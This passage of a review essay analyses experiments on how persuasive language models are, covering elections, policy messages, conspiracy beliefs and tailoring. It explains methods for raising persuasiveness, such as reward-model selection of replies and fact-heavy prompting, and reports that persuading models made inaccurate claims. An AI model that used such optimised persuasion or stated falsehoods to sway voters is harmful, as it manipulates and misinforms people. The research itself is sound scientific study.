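A meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, puts the human comparison on a wider footing. Hölbling and colleagues searched for experiments that compared machine and human persuaders directly, up to May 2025. Of 112 papers they kept seven, with 17,422 participants and twelve separate estimates. They expressed each result as Hedges' g:

g ≈ (average with the machine − average with the human) ÷ typical spread of the answers

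with a small correction for small samples. The pooled value was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. This does not mean that machines failed to persuade. A g of zero means that machine and human did equally well, and both may have moved opinion a good deal.

The interval is also wider than it looks. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, it runs from about 1.2 points in favour of humans to 2.3 points in favour of machines. A 2-point advantage would be very large for a policy message whose total effect is 3 points.

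A bigger problem is that the twelve estimates disagree. Hölbling and colleagues put I² at 76%, which means that roughly three-quarters of the variation between estimates reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Suppose a machine beats a human by 4 points in a debate and loses by 4 points when both tell a sad story. The average difference would be zero, which describes neither case. The actual studies were at least this varied. They included GPT-3's vaccination messages, which readers rated for effectiveness; Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempts to steer people's answers in a quiz; GPT-4's political debates; and the Iranian and Russian propaganda.

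Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the subject or the format made a difference. None had a significant effect when tested separately, and fixed messages had an effect only 0.05 smaller than conversations did. When they put all three into one analysis, that gap grew to 0.49. This would be a very large effect, and they warn that it may come from overfitting, which happens when an analysis has so many adjustable parts that it can fit chance patterns in the data.

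Their list of studies supports the warning. Every GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 estimate came from a fixed message and every Claude estimate from a conversation, so readers can't tell from those results whether a difference comes from the model or the format. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, in one paper on political debates and another on health stories. The same analysis also ranked GPT-3 as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

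The result also depends on which studies are included. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had a team of AI agents carry out an entire meta-analysis of nearly the same question. The agents included eight papers and found a g of 0.143 (interval 0.059 to 0.226), which would be a clear advantage for machines. Five of the eight papers were also among the original seven. Of the three additions, one had come out after the earlier search, one was on a site that Hölbling and colleagues had not searched, and one should have been excluded because it measured which messages people preferred. The agents missed one of the original papers and could not download another.

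Taherinezhad and colleagues regard 0.143 and 0.02 as broadly similar, because the difference lies within a tolerance of 0.20 that other researchers have used for repeated analyses. That tolerance is too wide here, since a result of no difference and a result favouring machines would count as similar. The agents' question was also broader. It covered messages "compared with non-LLM or human-authored control messages", so the comparison message did not have to come from a person trying to persuade. The higher figure is better evidence that such averages are fragile than that machines have become more persuasive than people.

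### Conversations about candidates

Voters usually know more about presidential candidates than about a carbon tax, and feel more loyalty to them. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tried to change voters' minds about the candidates through conversation in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). They recruited 2,306 Americans in late August and early September 2024, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. The participants placed themselves between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers randomly assigned them to talk with a model arguing for one or the other.

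The model was instructed to be positive, respectful and factual, and to acknowledge the person's own views, according to the journal's press release (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Participants knew that it would try to persuade them. Each exchanged three rounds of messages with it (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The conversations lasted roughly six minutes (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

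The model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters less, though published accounts disagree on how much. Waldron (2026) gives 1.51 points in the Cornell University article *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, while Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, gives 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. People who already supported the model's candidate became only slightly warmer. Bai and colleagues found the reverse with fixed messages, which moved existing supporters more.

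The shift of 3.9 points was about four times the effect of the video advertisements that researchers had tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. That ratio has received a lot of attention, but the advertisements had a very small effect, so four times that effect is still small. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that the shift was "not a huge effect". The six-minute conversations also lasted as long as twelve thirty-second advertisements, and a paid survey participant gives a chatbot more attention than most people give to a commercial break.

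Few of the Americans changed their voting plans, since a shift of this size seldom takes anyone past the midpoint of the scale.

Conversations had much larger effects in the other two countries. Lin and colleagues recruited 1,530 Canadians in the week before the April 2025 federal election. The models argued for the Liberal Mark Carney or the Conservative Pierre Poilievre. They also recruited 2,118 Poles in the two weeks before the May 2025 presidential election, where the models argued for the centrist Rafał Trzaskowski or the right-wing Karol Nawrocki. In both countries, conversations moved opposition voters' attitudes and voting intentions by about 10 points.

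Rand's explanation, reported by 404 Media, is that Americans had already heard most of what a chatbot could tell them. Harris and Trump were familiar and the campaign had dominated the news, whereas a Canadian campaign starts only shortly before the vote. The team's experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs fits this account, since most voters had presumably heard little about the measure and the effect again reached double digits. In a *Science* commentary, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle (2025) adds that strong party loyalties make opinions about national candidates especially hard to change. The explanation is plausible, but the three countries and the ballot measure differ in too many ways for these comparisons to confirm it.

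### Facts, true and false

The models in these conversations used mostly facts and evidence. The researchers checked the conversations for 27 rhetorical strategies and found that supplying factual information was among the best predictors of success. The models seldom used emotional appeals or explicit calls to vote, and these worked less well. This correlation could arise because people who are open to persuasion ask more questions and so receive more facts.

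Lin and colleagues therefore tested the role of facts directly by forbidding some of the models to use any. The effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, according to Science in Poland. This is much stronger evidence that the facts produced the effect, although a model forbidden to mention facts probably also produces vaguer and more awkward arguments, which could account for part of the fall.

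The persuading models' claims were not always true, even though the models had explicit instructions to stick to the truth. Lin and colleagues had a model check thousands of claims, after comparing its judgments with those of professional fact-checkers. Most claims were accurate, but in all three countries the persuading models made more inaccurate claims for the right-leaning candidate than for the other one.

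Because the checker might be politically biased, the researchers also had politically balanced groups of ordinary people judge claims, and found the same imbalance. Rand thinks the imbalance comes from the training text, since earlier studies found that people on the right share more inaccurate claims online, and a model trained on the internet would pick them up. This is reasonable, but the experiments did not test it. They covered only three pairs of candidates, and a model might also run short of accurate material about a particular politician, regardless of party.

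The imbalance may make less difference to voters than one would hope. Argyle writes that false claims were just as persuasive as true ones. Accurate claims can also mislead by leaving out relevant facts.

Vargiu and Nai point out that these results come from controlled experiments. In an actual campaign, people can ignore a chatbot, and they hear the other side from someone else soon afterwards.

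### A conversation that did no better than one message

The results so far suggest that a conversation is a more powerful tool than a leaflet. Argyle and colleagues set out to show this in May 2024 and failed. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819, using GPT-4 for both. Apart from people with neutral views, everyone in the treatment groups met arguments against their own position. There were four versions of the persuasion:

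- a single generic message;
- a single message adapted to the reader's background and views;
- a conversation of six turns in which GPT-4 argued its case directly;
- a conversation of six turns modelled on motivational interviewing, a counselling technique in which the interviewer asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change.

The control groups read or chatted about board games. Argyle and colleagues predicted that the persuasive effect would grow down the list, from the generic message to the motivational interview.

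The generic message, the adapted message and the direct conversation had similar effects. Where persuasion worked, it moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on opinions about immigration. Willingness to vote for a candidate who held the argued position shifted about as much as opinion did.

The results from Canada and Poland help explain why the interview failed. Argyle and colleagues had told GPT-4 not to introduce new arguments during the interview and to work with whatever the person brought up. In effect, these instructions removed the facts, and that removed most of the persuasion.

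The researchers also asked whether people now saw their political opponents as more reasonable or more worthy of respect. On immigration, people's views of their opponents did not improve, even though their opinions had moved closer together. On schools, only the two kinds of conversation improved people's views of their opponents, perhaps because many of those conversations were about tolerance.

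### Does conversation beat a fixed message?

The largest direct test of conversations against fixed messages comes from the *Levers* experiments. As a side comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their British participants a 200-word persuasive message to read instead of a conversation. The conversation was more persuasive by 2.94 points (41%) with GPT-4o and by 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. These figures imply an effect of about 7 points for each model's message and a little over 10 for its conversation.

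| | Argyle and colleagues | *Levers* comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Americans | British adults |
| Models | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 |
| Subjects | immigration; teachers' political views | drawn from 707 political issues |
| Starting opinions | opposed or neutral | any |
| Conversation | six turns, compulsory | two to ten turns, seven on average |
| Effect of a generic message | roughly 2.5–4 points | about 7 points |
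| Effect of a direct conversation | roughly 2.5–4 points | a little over 10 points |

Sample size probably doesn't explain why Argyle and colleagues did not find a 3-point advantage like the one in the *Levers* experiments. They had only about 300 people in each group, but they calculate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points.

But the advantage of conversations may not be the same number of points everywhere. If a conversation is 41% to 52% more persuasive than a message, and the message moves opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, the advantage is between 1 and 2 points. Much of that range is at or below what Argyle and colleagues could detect, so their results are compatible with a proportional advantage like the one in Britain. They are hardly evidence for it, though, because single messages sometimes did slightly better than conversations.

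The messages and conversations all had smaller effects in the American experiments, probably because of the issues chosen. Argyle and colleagues chose two divisive issues, while a list of 707 must include many that people have barely considered. The participants' starting opinions can't explain the smaller effects, because most of the Americans began as opponents, who tend to move further. The issue also mattered within the American experiments, where GPT-4 moved liberals further towards the conservative position on schools than on immigration.

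None of this explains why conversation *added* so little in America, but the instructions might. Argyle and colleagues asked GPT-4 to use tactics from persuasion research and to imitate the way citizens ordinarily try to persuade one another, which doesn't usually involve citing many figures. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned one of eight strategies at random, and the most persuasive was the one that called for as many facts as possible. The newer models may also have had more facts to offer. The *Levers* experiments varied the model, the instructions and the subject, but the advantages of 41% and 52% are overall figures for two models, so they don't show how much the instructions or the subject contributed.

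The measured effect also depends on which outcome researchers choose. Lin and colleagues measured preferences between candidates, which in the United States moved by 2 to 4 points even in conversations full of facts. The 7 points for a 200-word message in Britain do not show that fixed messages are more persuasive than conversations, because views of Donald Trump may be harder to change than views on local transport policy.

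The British comparison also may not isolate the effect of being able to reply, because the conversations contained more argument than the messages. They took nine minutes on average, whereas most people can read 200 words in about one. Argyle and colleagues tried to keep the argument constant across the two formats. They had another model summarise the main argument in each text, and the summaries for messages and conversations largely overlapped. If conversations persuade because they supply more facts, this precaution may have removed their advantage.

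The British result is good evidence that a long conversation changes opinions more than a short message does, but weaker evidence that the difference comes from answering people's objections. A fairer test would give one group a conversation and another a fixed text of the same length with the same claims, to see whether the replies still increased the effect. A campaign might need a different comparison, because in the nine minutes one voter spends talking to a model, nine others could each read a message with about two-thirds of the effect.

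## What makes a model more persuasive, and what happens to accuracy

The average conversation in the *Levers* experiments moved opinion by 9.4 points, but some combinations of model, training and instructions did far better than others. Hackenburg and colleagues designed the three experiments, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025, to find out which of these factors matter. (The total of 76,977 participants includes repeats. The number of different people was 42,357, all in Britain.)

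A computer randomly assigned each person to one of 19 models and one of eight persuasion strategies. In the later experiments, it also randomly chose whether the model had extra training in persuasion. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

### Model size

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into teaching it to predict text. Compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Across 17 models without persuasion training, the relationship was

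persuasive effect ≈ constant + 1.59 × log₁₀(compute)

where log₁₀ rises by 1 each time compute grows tenfold. Every tenfold increase is therefore worth about 1.6 points (confidence interval 1.07 to 2.13). The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, moved opinion by 1.2 points, which could be chance. Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 5,000 times as much compute, moved it by 8.7.

Larger models often come from companies that also put more work into post-training, so an apparent effect of size could be due to post-training. To separate the two, the researchers gave most of their open-weight models the same training in ordinary conversation. Among these models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 1.8-point gain in persuasion. Among models post-trained by the companies themselves, the gain was only 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9.

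In the third experiment, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), though both are probably much larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, presumably the same size as the March one, moved it by 8.6 points. Across all the conditions of that experiment, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older. By the formula, gaining 3.5 points from size alone would take about 160 times as much compute.

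OpenAI does not publish what it changed between the two versions, but an open-weight model gives a similar result. The researchers tested the same underlying model, Qwen1.5-72B, with their own conversation training and with its developer's. The effect was 6.3 points with the researchers' training and 8.7 with the developer's. As far as outsiders know, neither kind of training was meant to make the model more persuasive.

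### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two methods that did aim at persuasion. In the first, they trained models further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, so that the models would imitate the chatbot's writing.

The second method used a reward model, which scores candidate replies by how much they are likely to change the person's opinion. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to do this, using 56,283 conversations whose outcomes they knew. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

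Suppose a participant writes that executions save money because the state no longer has to feed the prisoner. A chatbot arguing for abolition drafts twelve replies, of which these are three (the scores are invented):

| Draft reply | Predicted change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Says that it is heartless to think about money | −1 |
| Changes the subject to wrongful convictions | +2 |
| Gives figures for what death penalty trials and appeals cost | +4 |

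The program sends the third reply and discards the rest. When the participant answers, it starts again with twelve new drafts. The persuading model is unchanged, so the whole gain comes from discarding weaker drafts. The reward model doesn't check the cost figures, so a false figure that people tend to find convincing would score as well as an equally convincing true one.

The table gives the persuasive effects of two open-weight models, in points, with each kind of training.

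| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Imitation | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Selection | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

Selection added 2.3 points on average. Imitation added 0.3, which could be chance. Imitation may have added so little because some conversations changed opinions a lot only when the participant was easy to persuade, so copying the chatbot's side would teach a model little, but the experiment did not test this.

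Selection raised the small model's effect by 51%, to about the level of the August 2024 GPT-4o (8.6 in the same experiment). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass large companies' safeguards. The experiment only partly supports this, because an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the replies but GPT-4o scored them. The researchers had trained that scorer through OpenAI's service on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Someone avoiding the large companies would need an open-weight scorer and a similar collection of conversations.

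Selection had a much smaller effect on the companies' own models, adding 0.6 points on average, probably because these models write more consistent replies and so give the reward model less to choose between.

### Instructions

One of the eight strategies was a basic request to be as persuasive as possible, with no advice on how. The table compares the other strategies with this basic request. The last two columns come from the third experiment, which used only recent commercial models.

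| Strategy | Effect compared with the basic request, all experiments | Same, third experiment | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | +2.3 | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Debating techniques from the UK Parliament | +1.3 | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Free choice among all the strategies | +1.4 | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Showing that other people agree | 0.0 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 |
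| Basic request | – | – | 4.3 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |
| Moral reframing | −0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |

The fact-heavy strategy moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from the basic request, which gave no advice on strategy. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two strategies from research on human persuaders, both did worse than the basic request. Moral reframing connects a position to values the reader already holds, for example by presenting abolition of the death penalty to a conservative as a limit on state power. Deep canvassing begins with a long effort to draw out the other person's views.

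These strategies may still work well for people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a machine may be at a disadvantage when using them, for instance if participants think it has less empathy. A personal story, such as one about a cousin on death row, also loses some of its effect if the reader suspects that a machine invented it.

### Claim density as an explanation

The most persuasive strategies also produced many fact-checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues propose that this is the main reason some models, training methods and instructions are more persuasive than others. They call the number of these claims in a conversation its information density, referred to here as claim density. "Britain last hanged someone in 1964" would count towards it, but an opinion such as "hanging is barbaric" would not.

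GPT-4o identified 466,769 claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and the average of their counts correlated with GPT-4o's counts at 0.87.

Across the eight strategies, claim density and persuasive effect had a correlation of 0.77. The interval is very wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, because there are only eight strategies to compare. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. Claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effect across all the combinations tested, and for 75% among the companies' models.

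The computer randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims. The experiment therefore shows that the fact-heavy instruction caused the extra 2.3 points, but not that the number of claims did. An instruction to use facts can also change a model's tone, the length of its replies and the quality of its reasoning, and any of these might explain part of the gain.

Some of the study's own figures fit poorly with the idea that models persuade more by making more fact-checkable claims. In the third experiment, models that tried to show that other people agreed made almost three times as many claims as models with the basic request, yet they persuaded less. A poll result is a fact-checkable claim, but the only reason it gives the reader to change sides is that others have. Selection by the reward model added about 1.15 claims per conversation to the open-weight models. At 0.30 points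 per claim, that would raise persuasion by about 0.35 points, but selection raised it by 2.3.

Comparing models under the fact-heavy instruction raises another problem. After the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they had learned a lot.

| Model, third experiment | Claims per conversation | "Learned a lot" | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 75 | 11.8 |
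| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 27.8 | 80 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 79 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10.9 | 72 | 10.4 |

Grok-3 made the most claims by a wide margin but ranked third in persuasion. People's ratings of how much they had learned match the persuasive effects much better than the number of claims does. Perhaps a claim helps only if the reader takes it in and finds it relevant, which seldom happens by the thirty-fifth claim. But the ratings may also match because people who have just changed their minds are more willing to say they learned something.

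### The loss of accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues found that 81% of the claims models made were accurate. They had a version of GPT-4o with web search score each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and counted those above 50 as accurate. These scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of human fact-checkers.

The fact-heavy instruction lowered the share of accurate claims for every commercial model in the third experiment. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under the other strategies to 62% under the fact-heavy one. It fell from 82% to 72% for GPT-4.5 and from 73% to 45% for Grok-3, so most of Grok-3's factual claims were wrong. For the August 2024 GPT-4o, it fell only from 90% to 84%.

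The number of accurate claims can rise even when the percentage of claims that are accurate falls. The March 2025 GPT-4o made an estimated 17 accurate and 11 inaccurate claims in a fact-heavy conversation, compared with about 7 and 2 in other conversations.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers or the companies changed the training. Using the reward model to select replies made the open-weight models more persuasive but lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

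Newer and larger models were not reliably more accurate either. In the second experiment, 70% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate, compared with 83% for GPT-3.5, which was more than two years older. (Only comparisons within one experiment are safe. GPT-4.5 and the August 2024 GPT-4o both scored 9 to 11 points higher in the third experiment than in the second, a few weeks earlier.)

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive a model could be if the most effective options were combined. They used machine learning to predict which combinations of model, training, strategy and personal information would persuade most, then examined the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasion.

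| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect, all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Persuasive effect, initial opponents | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16% | 30% |

The predictions for each conversation came from other participants' data, so that chance results would not determine the choice. By these figures, a person encountered about seven inaccurate claims in one of the most persuasive conversations, compared with about one in an average conversation.

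### Whether the false claims do the persuading

Persuasion and inaccuracy could rise together for two reasons. False claims might be more persuasive, since a writer can invent statistics to fit the argument. Or a model made to supply many facts might run out of those it can state reliably and start making errors, in which case the false claims would be a by-product of supplying more facts.

The evidence favours the second explanation. In the second experiment, Llama 3.1 405B was 0.7 points less persuasive when the researchers told it to use made-up information than when they gave it the ordinary fact-heavy instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. But this was a weak test, because the instruction to deceive lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

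Training a model by imitation raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasion essentially unchanged. Because this training was assigned at random, the result is good evidence that a developer can remove some falsehoods without making a model less persuasive.

The researchers then compared combinations that made the same number of claims but different numbers of inaccurate ones. More inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion in any experiment. In the third, each additional accurate claim was associated with a gain of 0.31 points and each additional inaccurate one with a gain of about 0.01, which would mean that false claims barely help persuade.

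That last result is only a correlation, and another study points the other way. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. This suggests that false claims contributed something, as Argyle also wrote of the experiments on candidates. A false claim may well be about as persuasive as a true one that sounds equally plausible. The first explanation requires false claims to be more persuasive than true ones, and none of these results suggests that they are.

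The distinction helps a developer who wants to correct a model without weakening its arguments, but it does little for participants, who come away with the wrong figures either way.

### A test on newer models

Two experiments by Chen and colleagues, on the $15 minimum wage and college fees, are the most serious challenge to the claim-density account. The first, in August 2025, had 12,988 American participants, and four models argued for lower fees or against the minimum wage. The second, in November, had 6,157 participants, and its models argued against whatever each person already believed. Chen and colleagues mainly report the percentage-point rise in the share of people on the model's side, so their figures are not comparable with the *Levers* averages.

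They also compared the models with campaign advertisements. This part of the first experiment improves on earlier comparisons because the computer assigned people in the same survey to a conversation about college fees, a 43-second video in favour of the lower fees or an unrelated video. Lin and colleagues had compared their chatbots with advertisements from other researchers' experiments, which had different participants. The conversations about college fees raised support by 20.3 points, and the advertisement raised it by 13.5.

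A technical fault replaced the minimum wage advertisement with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues estimated its effect from their own earlier experiment, adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. The estimate was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the conversations. The earlier experiment had found no clear difference between advertisements and an older model, Claude 3.5.

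The chatbots did have an advantage over the video in this setting, but a conversation could last more than eight minutes, about eleven times as long as the video. Participants in both groups also had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds, whereas broadcasters can't require viewers to keep watching.

The models ranked similarly both times. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November, followed by Google's and OpenAI's models, and Grok 4 was usually last. The ranking is less certain at the top than at the bottom. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people on its side by 18.7 points and GPT-5 by 15.6, but their effects on the full five-step agreement scale were nearly equal. When arguing for the more conservative position, the two models raised that share equally, and GPT-5 had the larger estimated effect on the full scale.

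Half of the conversations used the basic request, and half used the fact-heavy instruction that had worked best in the *Levers* experiments. The table shows the percentage-point rise in the share of people on the model's side.

| Model | Basic request | Fact-heavy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 | 12.7 |
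| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Overall, the instruction made no clear difference. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect by about a quarter and GPT-5's by almost half, though without it GPT-5 was as persuasive as any model in the table. These losses can't reflect a general trait of OpenAI's models, because GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 GPT-4o had gained more than most from the same instruction. Claude and Grok were slightly more persuasive with it, but the August gains are small enough to be due to chance.

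### Which strategies went with persuasion

Chen and colleagues analyzed 4,790 of the conversations to explain the differences in effect. They had one model read batches of conversations and suggest possible explanations, rather than starting from a list of known strategies. Another model then rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each of the ten strategies that emerged.

Calls to action, such as suggesting that the participant contact a state representative, had the strongest link with persuasion. Each extra point on that rating was associated with 0.38 more steps of opinion change on the five-step scale. GPT-5 used such calls far more than the other models when given only the basic request. Rebutting the participant was associated with less persuasion, and using named sources and numbers had no detectable link with it.

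The strategies were not assigned at random, so the first two results could easily reflect how participants were already responding. A chatbot is likely to suggest writing to a politician once the participant has started to agree, and to keep rebutting a participant who won't change their mind. Chen and colleagues give the same warning. Their finding on sources and numbers is also a correlation, and it uses a rating of how prominent the evidence was, not a count of claims.

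### How much of the claim-density account survives

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of outcome measure. On the full five-step scale, which is closer to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured, the fact-heavy instruction was level or slightly ahead on both issues in both experiments. If one step is worth 25 points on a 0–100 scale, its advantage was 0.1 to 1.6 points, compared with 2.3 in Britain. So the instruction may still help a little on average, although it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 less persuasive on this scale too.

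Newer models may also use facts with less prompting. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) audited five models in everyday conversations where nobody had asked for persuasion. The models tried to persuade in nearly every conversation, mostly with logic and quantitative evidence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a newer chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, about 2.9 times the average in the *Levers* experiments, though this was not a controlled comparison. If a model already supplies plenty of evidence, telling it to add more may only displace other things that help persuade. This would fit Grok-3's result, but it does not explain why GPT-5 lost so much and Claude did not.

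The opposite test, taking facts away, has given more consistent results. When Lin and colleagues forbade their models to use facts, the effect shrank by more than half. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran a similar test on belief in conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts*. Each of 1,290 Americans named a theory they believed, and GPT-4 tried to talk them out of it. The table shows the average fall in belief, on a 0–100 scale, for four of the versions tested.

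| Version | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 points |
| Told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 points |
| Told to keep replies short | 13.8 points |
| Told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |

The computer assigned the versions at random, so the result for the last version is strong evidence that substance matters. But the instruction ruled out reasoned argument as well as facts, so the result does not show the effect of facts alone. Chen and colleagues also warn that such bans may make a model argue worse in general.

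The version with short replies comes closest to testing claim density. Its conversations contained an average of 17.7 claims, compared with 26.2 in the standard version. If each claim added 0.30 points, as in the *Levers* experiments, the shorter conversations should have done about 2.6 points worse. Instead, they did an estimated 2.7 points better, with an interval from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better, which just excludes the predicted loss. This is only modest evidence against a fixed effect per claim, because the subject was different, a different model counted the claims, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 points or more.

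The randomised results therefore support a narrower account than the original one. Removing evidence and argument makes a model much less persuasive, and asking for more evidence helped the models of early 2025. The evidence that each additional claim adds persuasion is correlational. There is also randomised evidence that more emphasis on facts can reduce persuasion, as it did for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

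The trade-off with accuracy is just as uncertain for newer models. In the *Levers* experiments, the instruction that made models most persuasive also made them least accurate. GPT-5 was most persuasive without that instruction, and Chen and colleagues did not report how many of its claims were true.

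## Tailoring arguments to the individual reader

A campaign could have a model write a different argument for each voter, based on the person's age, party, personality or past statements. This is called tailoring, personalisation or microtargeting. Campaigns tried it long before language models, but a person had to write each version. During the 2016 US presidential election, the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target political advertisements, as Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) recount in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*.

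Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) write in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* that the firm probably exaggerated its success. They worry more about software that guesses people's personalities from their online behaviour and then has a model write advertisements to match, which they call a "manipulation machine". The guessing may need little data, since *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reports that language models can infer political preferences from a single tweet. A chatbot that remembers its users might also adapt to their politics without any campaign asking it to.

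People use the word "personalised" for three different things. Suppose a campaign against the death penalty has a list of voters:

- **Tailoring:** the campaign tells the model that one voter is a 60-year-old Republican and asks for an argument that suits her.
- **Replying:** the model answers her objection about victims' families, which it can do without knowing anything else about her.
- **Choosing whom to contact:** the campaign writes to her and not to her neighbour, perhaps because she is undecided. Both might have received the same text.

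A model that wins her over by answering her objection has not shown that her age or party was any use to it.

### When tailoring can help

Tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different arguments. In this invented example, each number is how many points an argument would move a group.

| | Argument about cost | Argument about wrongful convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 3 | 6 |
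| Republicans | 2 | 4 |

Republicans are harder to persuade, but wrongful convictions is the better argument for both groups, so the campaign should send it to everyone and tailoring adds nothing. If the cost argument moved Republicans by 6 points and the other by only 2, the best single argument (cost) would average 4.5 points across two equal groups, while the right argument for each group would average 6. In general,

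gain from tailoring = average effect of each person's best message − average effect of the best single message

This is the most that tailoring could add if the model knew exactly which message suited each reader. A model has to predict this, and if enough of its predictions are wrong, tailoring will persuade less than sending everyone the same message.

### Age, party and other facts

In July 2023, Hackenburg and Margetts tested tailored messages written by GPT-4 on 8,587 Americans. Participants first reported ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. Some then got a 200-word message tailored to between one and nine of these facts, which GPT-4 was instructed not to mention openly. Others got a message tailored to false information about them, a generic message or no message. The table shows the persuasive effects in points.

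| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages did no better than the generic ones, and the difference between them could be due to chance. On China and NATO they did significantly worse. Nor did more data clearly help, since each extra fact was associated with only 0.13 points more persuasion, which could also be chance. (Hackenburg and Margetts call the generic version the "best message", but GPT-4 simply wrote it without personal data. Nobody had tried several and picked the winner.)

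They suggest that the strongest arguments on these issues may appeal to nearly everyone. GPT-4 may also have misrepresented what particular groups believe or reduced them to stereotypes. A message written for the average retired Republican is poorly suited to one who opposes the death penalty on religious grounds.

Tailoring based on wrong information, on the other hand, seems to make messages less persuasive. Wrongly tailored messages had half the effect of generic ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similar pattern in appeals for donations. Falsely personalised appeals did worse than generic ones in both of its studies, while correctly personalised appeals did better than generic ones in only one. A campaign with an out-of-date voter file might therefore do better to send generic messages.

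### Personality and moral values

Tailoring has found more support in studies of psychological traits, though mostly on weaker measures. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. They asked versions of ChatGPT to write, for example, phone advertisements aimed at extraverts or introverts and speeches on climate change that appealed to loyalty, fairness or other moral values.

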